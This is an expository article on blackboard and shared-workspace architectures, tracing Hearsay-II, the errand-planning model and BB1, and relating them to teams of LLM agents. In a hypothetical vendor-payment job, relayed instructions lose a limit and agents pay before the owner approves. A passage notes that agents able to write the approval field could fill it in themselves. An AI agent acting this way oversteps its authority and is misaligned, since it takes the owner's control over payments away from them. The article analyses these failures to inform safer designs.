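# Blackboard and shared-workspace architectures for coordinating AI agents

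## Shared workspaces and the problem of passing on a goal

In a blackboard or shared-workspace architecture, several programs coordinate by reading from and writing to a common store, so none of them has to send instructions to another. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when the speech-understanding system Hearsay-II used specialist programs to interpret a spoken sentence together in one shared data structure. It matters again because people now give long jobs to teams of AI agents, and every agent needs to know what the person who ordered the job wants.

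The principal is the person or organisation whose goal the agents are meant to serve. The principal can easily give that goal to a single agent by typing it in. It is harder to get the goal to a tenth agent that another agent started an hour later to do one small part of the job.

### What an agent knows

An agent is a program, today usually a large language model (LLM) with tools, that reads, decides and acts over several steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools might search a database, edit a file or pay an invoice. On each pass through the loop, the model reads text and writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads on the next pass.

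The context window is all the text the model can use on one pass. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the standing instructions, earlier messages, tool definitions, tool results and the reply the model is still writing. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model.

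Whatever else the model knows, it learned in training, before the job existed. About the job itself, an agent knows only what someone has sent it and what it has looked up. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give this a formal shape. Without the subscripts for agent and time, their equation for an agent's action is

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

Here *o* is what the agent observes, including the part of the history it can see, and *m* is what it has retrieved from memory. *Q* is the task specification, which consists of the user's instruction, the goal and any outside constraints. The policy π turns all of this into an action. In the full notation, each agent has its own *o* and *m*, but all agents share the same *Q*. Real teams often break that assumption, because an agent several steps away from the principal may be working from another agent's account of *Q*.

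A large context window does not solve the problem even for one agent. Accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot. When the window is nearly full, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Anthropic's engineers warn that compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. A rule about what must not happen at the end of a job is a good example of such a detail. The engineers also recommend note-taking, in which the agent writes to a file outside the window and reads it back when needed. The agent can use this file to pass its goal on to its later self, and a shared workspace lets it pass the goal on to other agents as well.

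### Relaying a goal and posting it

In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, with whatever context the sender includes. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a customer-support program with separate agents for jobs such as order status and refunds, where one agent can transfer a case to the refund agent.

How much context an agent receives with a task depends on the software. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a subagent (an agent that another agent starts) normally begins with a fresh conversation. The parent writes it a prompt and gets back only its final message. The exception is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far. In OpenAI's kit, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation unless the developer sets a filter. In the handoff design that Microsoft (2026) describes, all the agents share one transcript.

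Copying the whole conversation keeps the principal's own words in view, at least until compaction, so it avoids much of the problem. It also fills every agent's window with material it mostly does not need. Anthropic presents the fresh start as a benefit for this reason, since a research subagent can go through dozens of files without any of them entering the main conversation. This makes relaying attractive in a long job with many agents, with each agent restating the goal, or its share of it, for the next. The alternative is to post the goal, which means putting the principal's words in a place where every agent can read them directly.

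A business owner might ask a team of agents to check pending vendor payments against purchase orders and delivery records, flag anything odd, and prepare a payment batch, but pay nothing until the owner approves. This example is based on a job given to agents in *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The request contains a task (check and prepare) and a limit (pay nothing yet). The agents have one tool for drafting a batch and another for issuing payments.

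Suppose agents restate the request three times. The lead agent tells a finance supervisor to validate the pending vendor payments and prepare the batch for approval. The word "approval" is now only a label on the batch, and the ban on paying is gone. The supervisor tells a third agent to match the payments with the purchase orders and get the approval batch ready to go out. The third agent asks a fourth, which has the payment tool, to finish processing the vendor batch. The fourth agent follows that instruction and pays the vendors.

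Each of the three messages describes the task adequately. The task survives because the next agent cannot do anything without it, so leaving it out would cause an immediate, visible failure. A missing limit causes no error until somebody pays. A ban on paying also looks irrelevant to an agent that only matches invoices with purchase orders, so there is little reason to include it. The gradual loss of the limit here is only an illustration, though. When the agents studied by Xu and colleagues lost a limit, they lost it at the first handoff in 88% of cases.

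In *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of how language-model agents communicate, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that when agents speak one after another, early inaccuracies carry into every later step, with a risk of what they call semantic drift. But *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), which ran a version of the game of telephone on chains of models explicitly told to re-encode the message faithfully, found no telephone effect with strong models. With a weak model relaying, results depended heavily on the message's format. The spread between formats was 8.7 times as large as with the strong models when scored by question answering, and 2.2 times as large on a measure that used no model as judge. The experimenters also planted a wrong value at the third step of the weak chains. Among chains where the planting worked, 83 to 100% still had the wrong value at the sixth step, depending on the format.

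So strong models can copy a message down a line if that is their job. But a lead agent dividing up the vendor work has to write a new, shorter message for an agent with a smaller task, which means leaving things out. The planted errors point to another weakness of the relay. An agent at the sixth step has nothing to check the message against unless the owner's request is posted where the agent can read it.

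### Goal drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its original goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in simulated stock trading. In the main test, an agent had standing instructions to maximise profit, while news items and stakeholder messages pushed it towards low-emission companies. The drift score was 0 when all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal, 0.5 for an even split, and 1 when all of it was in stocks that went against the goal. Over 30 steps, the 2025 models stayed at 0 apart from small fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

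The experimenters then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already gone off course. Several of them continued in the wrong direction, although the instruction to maximise profit was still in force. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 stayed on course consistently across the experiments. These models are now a year or more old, and their successors may well do better. But an agent joining a shared workspace is in a similar position, because it finds the goal in one place and other agents' unfinished work in another. If that work has drifted, posting the goal next to it may not be enough to keep the new agent on course.

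A narrower term for what happened to the vendor payments is constraint drift. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) defines it as a loss of operational force, in which the limit may still appear in a prompt or summary but no longer governs the action that matters. "Prepare the batch for approval" is a fair example.

Some departures from a plan are sensible. If the agents find a duplicate invoice and check that vendor first, the owner would presumably be pleased. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still lack a standard criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from drift. Limits are easier to judge, because a payment before approval is a breach however good the agent's reasons were.

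### What a shared workspace holds

A shared workspace is any store that several agents can read and at least some can write to, such as a database, a file, a code repository or a pool of messages. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) limits the term to a common pool that all agents can read and write to. The broader definition is better here because it is far from obvious that every agent should be able to write to the owner's instructions.

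*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a small formula for what such an agent works from. With the time index left out, it is

context*ᵢ* = *R*(*Mᵢ*, *qᵢ*) ∪ *R*(*M*shared, *qᵢ*)

Each agent has a private memory and can also query a common store, where a retrieval step picks out what matches the query. Posting the owner's goal puts it in the common store, but an agent receives it only if the retrieval step returns it. An agent that searches for "unpaid invoices" will get a list of invoices, but the results might not include the sentence saying that nobody may pay them yet.

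In the vendor job, the store would hold at least three kinds of content that need different handling. One is the objective record, which states the owner's goal and limits, here to check and prepare the batch but pay nothing before approval. Only the owner may change it. Changes are rare, but when one happens, every agent with an old copy risks acting on outdated instructions. If the owner approves the batch at noon and withdraws approval at one, an agent that last read the record at 12:30 will still treat the batch as approved and send payments it should have held.

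Many agents have good reason to write to shared plans and task lists, such as a list of which agent checks which vendor, and these change constantly. An agent with an outdated task list may check a vendor that another agent has already checked, which wastes effort but rarely does worse harm. Results are the output of the work, such as the list of anomalies or the draft batch. Normally the agent that did the work writes the result, and others build on it. The danger is that a correct result later goes out of date, for instance when someone corrects the purchase order that a batch was based on.

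*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) warns that agents without coordination overwrite each other's entries and read stale ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists ways of settling conflicts between writers: the last write wins, the store keeps every version, some number of agents must agree, the store blends the competing values according to each writer's confidence, or each region of the store has an owner. Blending might work for two agents' estimates of how likely an invoice is to be fraudulent, but it makes no sense for an instruction like "pay nothing before I approve", and a vote among the agents would be hardly better. The natural choice for the objective record is an owner and a version history, so that anyone can see what changed.

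### Blackboards, tuple spaces and stigmergy

A blackboard is a shared workspace with a control component. Specialists communicate only through the workspace, and the control component decides which of them acts next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version in which a controller watches the blackboard and activates an agent when that agent's preconditions are met. In the vendor job, the agent that drafts the batch would start once the anomaly check appeared on the board, without a message from the agent that ran the check.

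Writers on language-model agents often use "blackboard" more loosely. Yan and colleagues apply it to any central repository through which agents share information, with or without a controller. Even by that broad definition, blackboards were uncommon in 2025. Only six of the more than sixty systems in their table carry the label, and five of those combine the blackboard with direct messages. They also note that a central store can become a bottleneck, that it needs access permissions, and that one piece of misinformation in it can mislead every agent.

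Two related approaches, Linda and stigmergy, do without the controller. Linda, a programming model that David Gelernter developed at Yale in the 1980s, gives programs a shared pool of small records called a "tuple space". One program adds a record, and another reads or removes it by describing its pattern. The two programs need not know of each other or run at the same time. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build: the work that one insect leaves behind prompts the next insect's action. Both approaches allow a great deal of coordination without direct messages, but neither provides a record of the goal. A half-built termite mound contains no statement of what it is for, and agents that coordinate only through their unfinished work also lack a statement of its purpose.

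Whether a posted goal is safer for the business owner than a relayed one therefore depends on who can change the posted text, and whether that includes the agents. It also depends on how agents in the middle of a task find out that the owner has revised it, whether agents open the record before they act, and whether an agent that has read the limit keeps to it. The builders of Hearsay-II could largely ignore the last two questions because their specialists were conventional programs that read and did what their code told them to.

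## How Hearsay-II coordinated specialists through a blackboard

Hearsay-II recognised spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts and turned them into database queries. A team at Carnegie-Mellon University built it between 1973 and 1976, in a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme's targets, set in 1971, called for a system within five years that could accept connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Reddy, one of the builders, recalls in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the field had almost no experience with connected speech when this work began. The team's first attempt, Hearsay-I, already had specialist programs and a blackboard, but it handled fewer than 100 words.

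Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* why one kind of knowledge was not enough. Speakers pause, repeat themselves and pronounce the same word differently, and theories of speech are too imprecise to account for all this variation. A listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four candidate phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings", and every further doubtful word multiplies the number. The sound alone may not identify the right phrase, but the dictionary and the grammar can each rule out some candidates. The team therefore wrote a separate specialist program, called a knowledge source, for each kind of knowledge. They wrote about 40 in three years and threw many away, so each had to be easy to add or remove without changing the others.

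### Hypotheses, levels and links

The main unit on the blackboard was the hypothesis, a guess about one stretch of the recording. Each hypothesis had a label (such as the word FELDMAN), start and end times, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The scale was arbitrary, so a rating of 80 did not mean an 80% chance of being right.

Hypotheses sat on levels. Each level described the same recording in larger units than the level below it. These were the main ones in the version of September 1976:

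| Level | What a hypothesis stands for | Knowledge sources that create it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | A short stretch of sound, scored against 98 phone-like labels | SEG |
| Syllable | A class of similar-sounding syllables | POM |
| Word | One of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary | MOW, VERIFY |
| Word sequence | A run of words that could be neighbours in a sentence | WORD-SEQ |
| Phrase | A run of words that fits the full grammar | PARSE, CONCAT |

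Links connected each hypothesis to the ones that supported it, such as a phrase to its words and a word to its syllables. Erman and Lesser (1975) distinguish several kinds of link in their design report, *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*. With AND links, the upper hypothesis needs all of the lower ones. SEQUENCE links also fix the order of the lower hypotheses, while OR links treat them as alternatives. One word could support several rival phrases without being copied, and any information a knowledge source later added about that word applied to all of those phrases.

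Two hypotheses on the same level that overlapped in time were competitors, and both stayed on the blackboard. Hearsay-I had pursued one interpretation at a time and had to backtrack whenever one failed. Hearsay-II could set a weak hypothesis aside and return to it if the stronger ones failed.

### From one change to the next action

Each knowledge source had a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution. The condition for MOW, the word recogniser, was a new syllable hypothesis. Its action looked up the words that contain the syllable, scored them against the sound, and posted the best. Knowledge sources never called one another, and by design none contained information about which others existed.

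In HWIM, a speech system that Bolt Beranek and Newman built in the same DARPA programme, a control module called the other modules as subroutines, and the caller selected which data to pass on as relevant. The called module could add data that it had stored or could get by calling further modules, but it depended largely on the caller's selection, as the receiver does in a handoff. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, a knowledge source could use any entry on the blackboard, and the source that posted an entry did not need information about which others would use it.

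A cycle might begin when POM posts a new syllable. The blackboard monitor, a separate component, detects the change. Each knowledge source registers in advance the kinds of change it responds to, so the monitor can queue the relevant condition programs, in this case MOW's. The knowledge sources therefore do not have to keep searching the blackboard for work. When MOW's condition program runs, it searches for syllables MOW can use and adds an action to the queue for each match. The scheduler, Hearsay-II's control unit, calculates a priority for everything in the queue and runs the item with the highest priority. If that item is MOW's action, it posts new words on the blackboard, the monitor detects them, and the next cycle starts.

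The scheduler had to estimate an action's value before running it, using two descriptions that the condition program supplied. The stimulus frame was the set of hypotheses that had satisfied the condition. The response frame outlined the changes the action would probably make, such as adding new words between two given times. The scheduler compared these with the best hypotheses already on the blackboard for each level and each part of the sentence. It also considered how much processing had occurred since those hypotheses appeared, so a highly rated word gradually counted for less if no program had built it into a phrase.

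Erman and Lesser (1978) report in *Hearsay-II* that the queue often held more than 200 tasks to choose from. Running them all would have produced more hypotheses, each triggering further tasks. Erman and colleagues use the term "opportunistic problem solving" for a system's ability to exploit its best data and most promising methods at each moment. The order of work in Hearsay-II therefore differed for every sentence.

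### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

The worked example in the 1980 paper is a 2.25-second spoken question. The speaker already has a list of articles and wants to know whether any are by two particular authors.

In the first five steps, the lower levels fill up in order. SEG posts segments, POM posts syllables, and MOW posts 90 words, of which 86 are wrong. Of the six words in the question, MOW finds "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman", but misses "any" and "Feigenbaum".

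WORD-SEQ now looks for words that could be adjacent in both time and grammar. It posts four starting points, or islands: "are" at the start of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85), and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). PARSE finds all four grammatical, although only the first two are correct.

The system starts with the word "are". PREDICT lists the 292 words that the grammar allows after it, and VERIFY compares them with the sound and rejects 277. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" has the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", has only 65.

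"Are Reddy" now has the highest rating, but the scheduler cautiously tries other phrases rated nearly as high first. "Eight" yields nothing. The grammar allows 100 words before "and Feldman", of which 24 survive the comparison with the sound, and "Feigenbaum" has the highest rating of these, at 80. "Reddy" was rated 85, but "Feigenbaum" covers a much longer stretch of the recording and the scheduler gives weight to length, so it keeps working leftwards from "Feigenbaum".

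The words "by" (80) and "about" (75), both already on the blackboard, are among the candidates to precede "Feigenbaum and Feldman". After trying several extensions, the system rates "by" highest. One word that can come before "by" is "any", which VERIFY has already posted while extending "are" from the other end of the sentence. When CONCAT attaches "any", it finds that the phrase "are any" ends with the same word. It joins the two phrases through this shared entry, which neither side posted for the other, and produces a complete sentence with a rating of 85. Such mergers occurred in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80% of them were correct.

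The system continues because another sentence might score higher. STOP deactivates several dozen hypotheses that seem unlikely to lead to a better one. The scheduler then returns to "are Reddy" and extends it to "are Reddy cited by". Only "any" can follow, and it matches the sound there poorly (30). After a few more failed attempts, the queue holds nothing promising, and STOP accepts the sentence it has. SEMANT turns that sentence into an instruction to limit the list to articles by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

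Every word in the final sentence had passed a check against the sound segments. Even the last specialists to act could test a guess against this original evidence, which the last agent in a relay cannot do.

### When choosing the next step helped

Two experiments tested whether the scheduler was useful. One compared opportunistic scheduling with a version that did not order the actions. The unordered version ran all the condition programs, then all the actions they had produced, and then started again. Opportunistic scheduling had a word-by-word error rate of 29%, compared with 48% for the unordered version, and needed less than half the processing time.

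The other experiment compared two ways of searching at the phrase level. Island-driven search starts from the most credible phrases anywhere in the sentence, as in the example, while left-to-right search starts with single words at the beginning. The error rate was 33% for island-driven search and 53% for left-to-right search. On the sentences that both got right, island-driven search used 70% as much processing time. The gap within each comparison is large, but Erman and colleagues do not state how many sentences either one involved. They also warn against comparing error rates across the experiments, because the system, vocabulary and grammar changed in between.

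Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute found the opposite. In *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested each combination of four design choices on 60 simulated utterances, including whether to search from islands or from one end. Island-driving performed worse than some forms of left-to-right search, as it did in experiments with HWIM. Erman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the other two groups' use of single words as islands. Single-word ratings are unreliable, whereas WORD-SEQ supplied Hearsay-II with sequences of several words. Hearsay-II also performed worse than left-to-right search when it started from single-word islands.

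The benefit of opportunism depended on the ratings, which were poor at the lower levels. MOW's hypotheses included only about 75% of the words spoken. On average, a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth in credibility among 20 or so wrong ones for the same stretch of sound. In earlier versions, the scheduler had also chosen freely among segments, syllables and words, passing along each interesting hypothesis as soon as it appeared. Erman and colleagues found this ineffective and harmful. The September 1976 version therefore finished each low level before starting the next, and let the scheduler choose only after there were word sequences.

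The January 1976 version, which had no such fixed order, got about 10% of sentences right with a 250-word vocabulary. Its successor did far better with a vocabulary four times as large, but it also had almost entirely new knowledge sources, so the change in control can explain only part of the improvement. Erman and Lesser add that this sort of control requires more than reliable ratings, because its overhead is worthwhile only if there are very many alternatives or if each one takes a lot of work to examine.

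A control unit that picks the next agent by how promising the work on the blackboard looks will send that agent to the wrong place if agents give bad work high confidence scores. In that case, a fixed order of steps would be better.

The scheduler also adjusted how widely it searched. When several hypotheses had similar ratings, their extensions had similar priorities, so the system tried them all before choosing one. When one hypothesis was clearly ahead, the system continued with that one. Uncertainty hurt performance in a test on 34 sentences. Increasing the vocabulary from 250 to 1,011 words under the strictest type of grammar raised the semantic error from 5.9% to 11.8% and doubled the processing time. Keeping the vocabulary at 250 words but loosening the grammar raised the error further, to 20.6%.

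### The final test and HARPY

At the end of 1976, the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 sentences it had not processed before, averaging seven words each. It failed to transcribe 19% of them word for word, but its semantic error rate was only 9%. A semantic error meant that the database query differed from the one a perfect transcription would have produced. These results were close to what DARPA had asked for, with the important exception that DARPA wanted many speakers and the test had one. The 9% also represents only two sentences, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 28%. With a harder grammar, the semantic error rate was 26%.

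HARPY, a system by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy at the same university, did better on the same task without a blackboard. Its builders combined nearly all the knowledge in advance. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, compilation took 13 hours of computing and produced a network of 15,000 nodes in which every path from start to end was a legal sentence.

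To recognise a sentence, HARPY went through the sound segments from left to right and kept a score for each remaining path. After each segment it dropped the paths that scored too far below the best one, a method called beam search. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes. The search slowed down when many paths had similar scores, because more of them survived, and sped up when one path was well ahead. HARPY thus widened and narrowed its search much as Hearsay-II did, but it used a threshold instead of a scheduler.

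In the official results of September 1976, HARPY had a semantic error of 5% and Hearsay-II 9%. HARPY needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, while Hearsay-II needed 85 million. Small code changes reduced Hearsay-II's figure to about 60 million by the end of the year. The evidence for HARPY is much firmer, because the table that Erman and colleagues reprint lists 184 sentences from five speakers for HARPY and 22 sentences from one speaker for Hearsay-II. They nevertheless call the results directly comparable, since both systems had the same tasks and test data. HARPY was the only system in the programme that clearly met DARPA's targets.

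Erman and colleagues give three likely reasons for HARPY's better accuracy. First, HARPY was efficient enough to keep a path through several badly matching segments, while Hearsay-II had to discard candidates earlier and so was more likely to discard the right one. Second, HARPY had much better rules for the junctures between words. Third, its builders had tested and tuned it far more, partly because each test run took little computation and partly because they had settled its structure earlier.

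Only the first reason is entirely about architecture. HARPY had the juncture rules by historical accident, and Hearsay-II could have used them too. Tuning is partly about architecture, since a slow system is harder to tune. Reddy puts more weight on the design. In his view, compiling knowledge ahead of time made HARPY more efficient than any system could be if it interpreted its knowledge while running.

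The case for the blackboard was that it would handle problems HARPY could not. HARPY's compiler accepted knowledge only in a very restricted form, and its network grew rapidly as the language became more complex. Erman and colleagues expected this to become a serious obstacle in harder tasks, but had no test showing it. Reddy was less worried about the network's size because his group already had a version that kept the network on disk, with speed and accuracy comparable to HARPY's.

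### The costs of a general design

Erman and colleagues list generality first among the weaknesses of Hearsay-II. The blackboard worked well for exchanging results between knowledge sources, but poorly for the internal work of each one. Most knowledge sources kept private data structures for that work, such as a large table of which word can follow which. Attempts to move it onto the blackboard either failed or made the system intolerably slow. Erman and Lesser report that early versions of the grammar module stored half-finished parses on the blackboard, and that a later version with its own data structure was about a hundred times faster.

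Their other criticism, which HARPY had made obvious, is that Hearsay-II deliberated about every step. This makes sense only until somebody finds a good fixed procedure. Programmers can then compile that procedure and run it directly, and may no longer need the flexibility of a blackboard. For example, a payment job that always goes through the same checks in the same order can still use a shared record of what the owner wants, but it does not need a scheduler to decide what happens next.

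Coordination took fairly little computing. Changing an entry took 12 times as much as reading one, because the monitor had to check which knowledge sources the change might be relevant to. But there were 29 reads for every change, so this added only about 4% to the computing in a run. Maintaining the queue and calculating priorities added another 5 to 7%. Erman and Lesser consider such overheads acceptable for knowledge sources that do more than a tenth of a second of computing per action.

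A less obvious problem was that the scheduler could not easily determine how hypotheses fitted together. Each hypothesis carried information about itself and its immediate neighbours, but not about the whole interpretation it belonged to. In the January 1976 version, one waiting task might check a doubtful word, another might extend the phrase containing it, and a third might examine how two of the phrase's words ran together. The scheduler could not determine without considerable computation that all three served the same interpretation. Erman and Lesser blame this for some poor scheduling decisions. Shared task lists can have the same fault when each item describes a small job and nothing connects it to the overall goal.

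Complete independence between knowledge sources also added too much overhead. A knowledge source that could assume nothing about the others had to recheck the blackboard before every action, in case another source had changed it since the first joined the queue. Complete independence would also have required much more locking when several knowledge sources ran in parallel. In practice, the programmers made some assumptions about what kinds of change the other knowledge sources would make, without naming those sources.

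### What a knowledge source could not change

In the 1975 design, every knowledge source could read the whole blackboard and create, modify or delete any hypothesis, and knowledge sources used this ability to change one another's hypotheses. *Syntax and Semantics in a Distributed Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Mostow, 1976) describes a grammar module that could strengthen hypotheses posted by other modules. If the word "about" came just before a low-rated "beef", the grammar module could add support for "beef", because people often say "about" before naming a topic. The September 1976 version created new hypotheses where the older one would have revised the credibility of existing ones, and as a side effect it never deleted any.

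Such open access was workable because the system was designed to handle wrong entries. In the example, 86 of the first 90 words were wrong, and the system still found the right sentence. A false hypothesis was one rated guess among several, and other knowledge sources could reject it or add a higher-rated alternative. Yan and colleagues' warning that one false entry in a central store can mislead every agent applies much more to a store whose readers treat each entry as fact.

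Erman and Lesser stated the system's objective in 1975 as building the most plausible network of hypotheses that sufficiently covered the levels from sound to meaning. This objective was spread across parts of the program rather than posted on the blackboard. It was contained in the formulas for rating hypotheses, the scheduler's priority calculation, and STOP's rules for ending the run. The team chose the scheduling settings after watching training runs and did not change them during tests. A knowledge source could post many bad hypotheses, but it could not change the system's objective of finding the most credible reading of the sentence.

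The blackboard did contain entries that the team called goals. A knowledge source named WORD-CTL posted them to set how many words MOW should propose for each part of the recording, and could change them if the search stalled. These goals controlled the amount of effort but did not change the objective. Even for this limited use, Erman and Lesser found it awkward to express a request for work as if it were a guess about speech. They proposed a separate type of entry, the goal node, which a knowledge source could satisfy directly or break down into subgoals. They had not built it when they wrote, but later blackboard systems stored goals as entries.

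Hearsay-II did not need a record of its objective because the objective was the same for every spoken sentence. The business owner's instruction to pay nothing before approval applies to one job, and next month's may be different. Programmers cannot build the instruction into the scheduler in advance, so it has to go into the store with everything else, where an agent that can write as freely as a Hearsay-II knowledge source could change it.

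## Later blackboard systems that stored goals and plans as shared entries

Hearsay-II's design spread quickly to other problems of interpretation, such as reading text and analysing images. *Cognitive Processes in Planning* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1978; journal version 1979) applied it to producing plans instead. The report models a person planning a day's errands as a group of specialists that post decisions on a blackboard.

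Unlike an interpretation of speech, a plan has no recording to match. Whether it is good depends on what the planner wants, such as saving time or avoiding risk. The model therefore puts the planner's aims and standards on the blackboard, which has five planes:

| Plane | What the entries record | Example from the errand task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-plan | The problem definition, the general approach, policies, and criteria for evaluating a plan | The list of errands and the map |
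| Executive | Priorities, the current focus, and which specialist runs next | First decide what to do, then how |
| Plan abstraction | The kinds of action that would be useful | Do all the important errands |
| Knowledge base | Observations about the world | The vet is the closest important errand to the health club |
| Plan | The actions the planner intends to take | See the film just before collecting the car |

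Hearsay-II used a formula to set priorities and STOP's rules to end the run, whereas this model stores priorities as entries on the executive plane and ends planning when a complete plan meets the criteria on the meta-plan plane. A specialist able to lower those criteria could therefore end planning early, with a worse plan.

### An errand planner who changed his own goal

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth collected 30 recordings of five people thinking aloud as they planned errands in an imaginary town. Their report analyses only one recording in detail, chosen because it illustrated their points well. The study is therefore better evidence that people can plan this way than that they usually do.

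The subject of that recording leaves a health club at 11:00 and must collect his car by 5:30. He would like to see a film and has ten other errands, which is more than he can reasonably expect to finish. He sorts them into primary errands, which he must do, and secondary ones, which he can skip. Buying a gardening magazine is "definitely secondary", but he adds it to the plan because a short cut takes him past the newsstand. He later adds the pet store and two apartment viewings for the same reason. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth describe these additions as implicit amendments to his goal. The goal changed without his deciding to revise it, because his choice of route had made some extra errands convenient.

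The changes were harmless because every added errand was on the list he had been given. We can check this because the model stores the original list in the problem definition, separately from the outcomes the planner currently intends. If both were stored in a single entry, each change would have overwritten the instructions.

Early on, he decides to buy the groceries near the end of the day because they would rot. Later he has an hour to fill before the film, reasons that vegetables do not perish like ice cream, and moves the grocery store ahead of the film. He made this rule himself, so he is free to relax it, but he keeps to the deadline that came with the task and plans to reach the car at 5:05. A specialist that found the grocery rule and the deadline on a blackboard, each recorded simply as a constraint, could not tell which one it was allowed to relax without also knowing who had set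 each.

*Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth et al., 1979) describes a computer simulation of the model.

### BB1 and the control blackboard

Barbara Hayes-Roth carried the idea over into BB1, a general system for building blackboard programs, which she described in 1985. Its domain blackboard holds the solution to the problem, and its control blackboard holds a plan for solving it. The plan has three main kinds of entry. A strategy sets out several steps, a focus specifies the kind of action to prefer for now, and a heuristic is a rule for rating and choosing actions.

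*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes the three-step cycle that BB1 repeats. BB1 carries out the chosen action, updates the list of possible actions and rates them against the control plan, and then chooses the action with the highest rating. It selects control knowledge sources, the specialists that write the control plan, from the same list as all the others. When one runs, it may change the criteria BB1 uses to rate everything else.

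Their example is PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from biochemical constraints. It "anchors" a helix by finding where it can lie relative to a reference helix, and "yokes" two helices by applying the constraints between them. One decision took eight cycles:

- Cycle 27: The action with the highest rating, 196, is to yoke helices 2 and 3. PROTEAN cannot do this yet because helix 3 has no anchor. It runs the best action available, rated 92, which anchors helix 2.
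- Cycles 28 and 29: Two control knowledge sources respond. One has detected that helix 2 still has too many possible locations, and posts a focus on narrowing them down. The other, Enable-Priority-Action, responds to the blocked yoking action by posting a focus on anything that would get helix 3 anchored.
- Cycle 30: The scheduler rates all the waiting actions against five active focuses and chooses to anchor helix 3.
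- Cycle 31: Helix 3 now has its anchor, so another control knowledge source switches off the focus that asked for it.
- Cycles 32 and 33: PROTEAN narrows down the locations of helix 2 and switches off that focus too.
- Cycle 34: Two focuses from the original strategy remain, and PROTEAN finally yokes helices 2 and 3.

A programmer can find out why PROTEAN anchored helix 3 at cycle 30 by looking up the responsible entry on the control blackboard. Control decisions were harder to trace in Hearsay-II. Cohen points out in *The control of reasoning under uncertainty* that one complicated equation governed them all, with many parameters that the team had tuned by hand. Two of the system's builders wrote in 1977 that it seemed impossible to determine the best values. Cohen says that changing the strategy of such a system could take days or more of programming or adjusting parameters, whereas BB1's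 plans were easy to read and explain.

The same openness let PROTEAN change its own priorities as it ran. It gave control actions an overriding preference, so it normally carried out proposed changes to the plan before ordinary work. One of its knowledge sources posted even the top-level strategy, at cycle 0. This was reasonably safe because each control knowledge source was a fixed program that could post only the kinds of entry its programmer had provided for, whereas a language model with write access to such a blackboard could post any sentence.

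Enable-Priority-Action would be risky in the vendor job even if it worked as designed. Suppose the highest-rated action is to pay the vendors, and its unmet precondition is the owner's approval of the batch. Enable-Priority-Action would post a goal of getting the batch approved, which would raise the priority of every action that might produce an "approved" entry. One such action is to ask the owner. If agents can write to the approval field, a quicker one is to fill it in themselves. BB1 treats an unmet precondition as an obstacle to remove, which is right for a helix without an anchor. But the approval precondition is meant to block the payment until the owner agrees, and it works only if no agent can satisfy it alone.

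These subgoals can also form chains. If no available action would anchor helix 3, PROTEAN can look for an action that would make anchoring possible, then for one that would make that action possible, and so on. Johnson and Hayes-Roth note that this could continue indefinitely. They also stress that a chain may start from an intermediate goal produced by another part of the program, rather than from the ultimate goal of the job. Someone who checks each subgoal against the one before it may therefore still miss that the whole chain serves the wrong purpose.

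### A blackboard for goals

*Unifying Data-Directed and Goal-Directed Control* (Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka, 1982) added a second blackboard to Hearsay-II's design three years before Hayes-Roth described BB1, and for a different reason. When a condition program in Hearsay-II found too little information for its knowledge source to run, it left no record of what was missing. The scheduler therefore had no basis for favouring work that would supply it, and the design relied on important information turning up eventually.

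The goal blackboard has the same levels and dimensions as the data blackboard, which holds the hypotheses. A goal is a request for hypotheses of a certain kind in the corresponding region of the data blackboard, such as a vehicle position in a given area with a minimum credibility. A change on the data blackboard now produces goals instead of putting a knowledge source straight into the queue. A component called the planner then looks for knowledge sources that could satisfy those goals.

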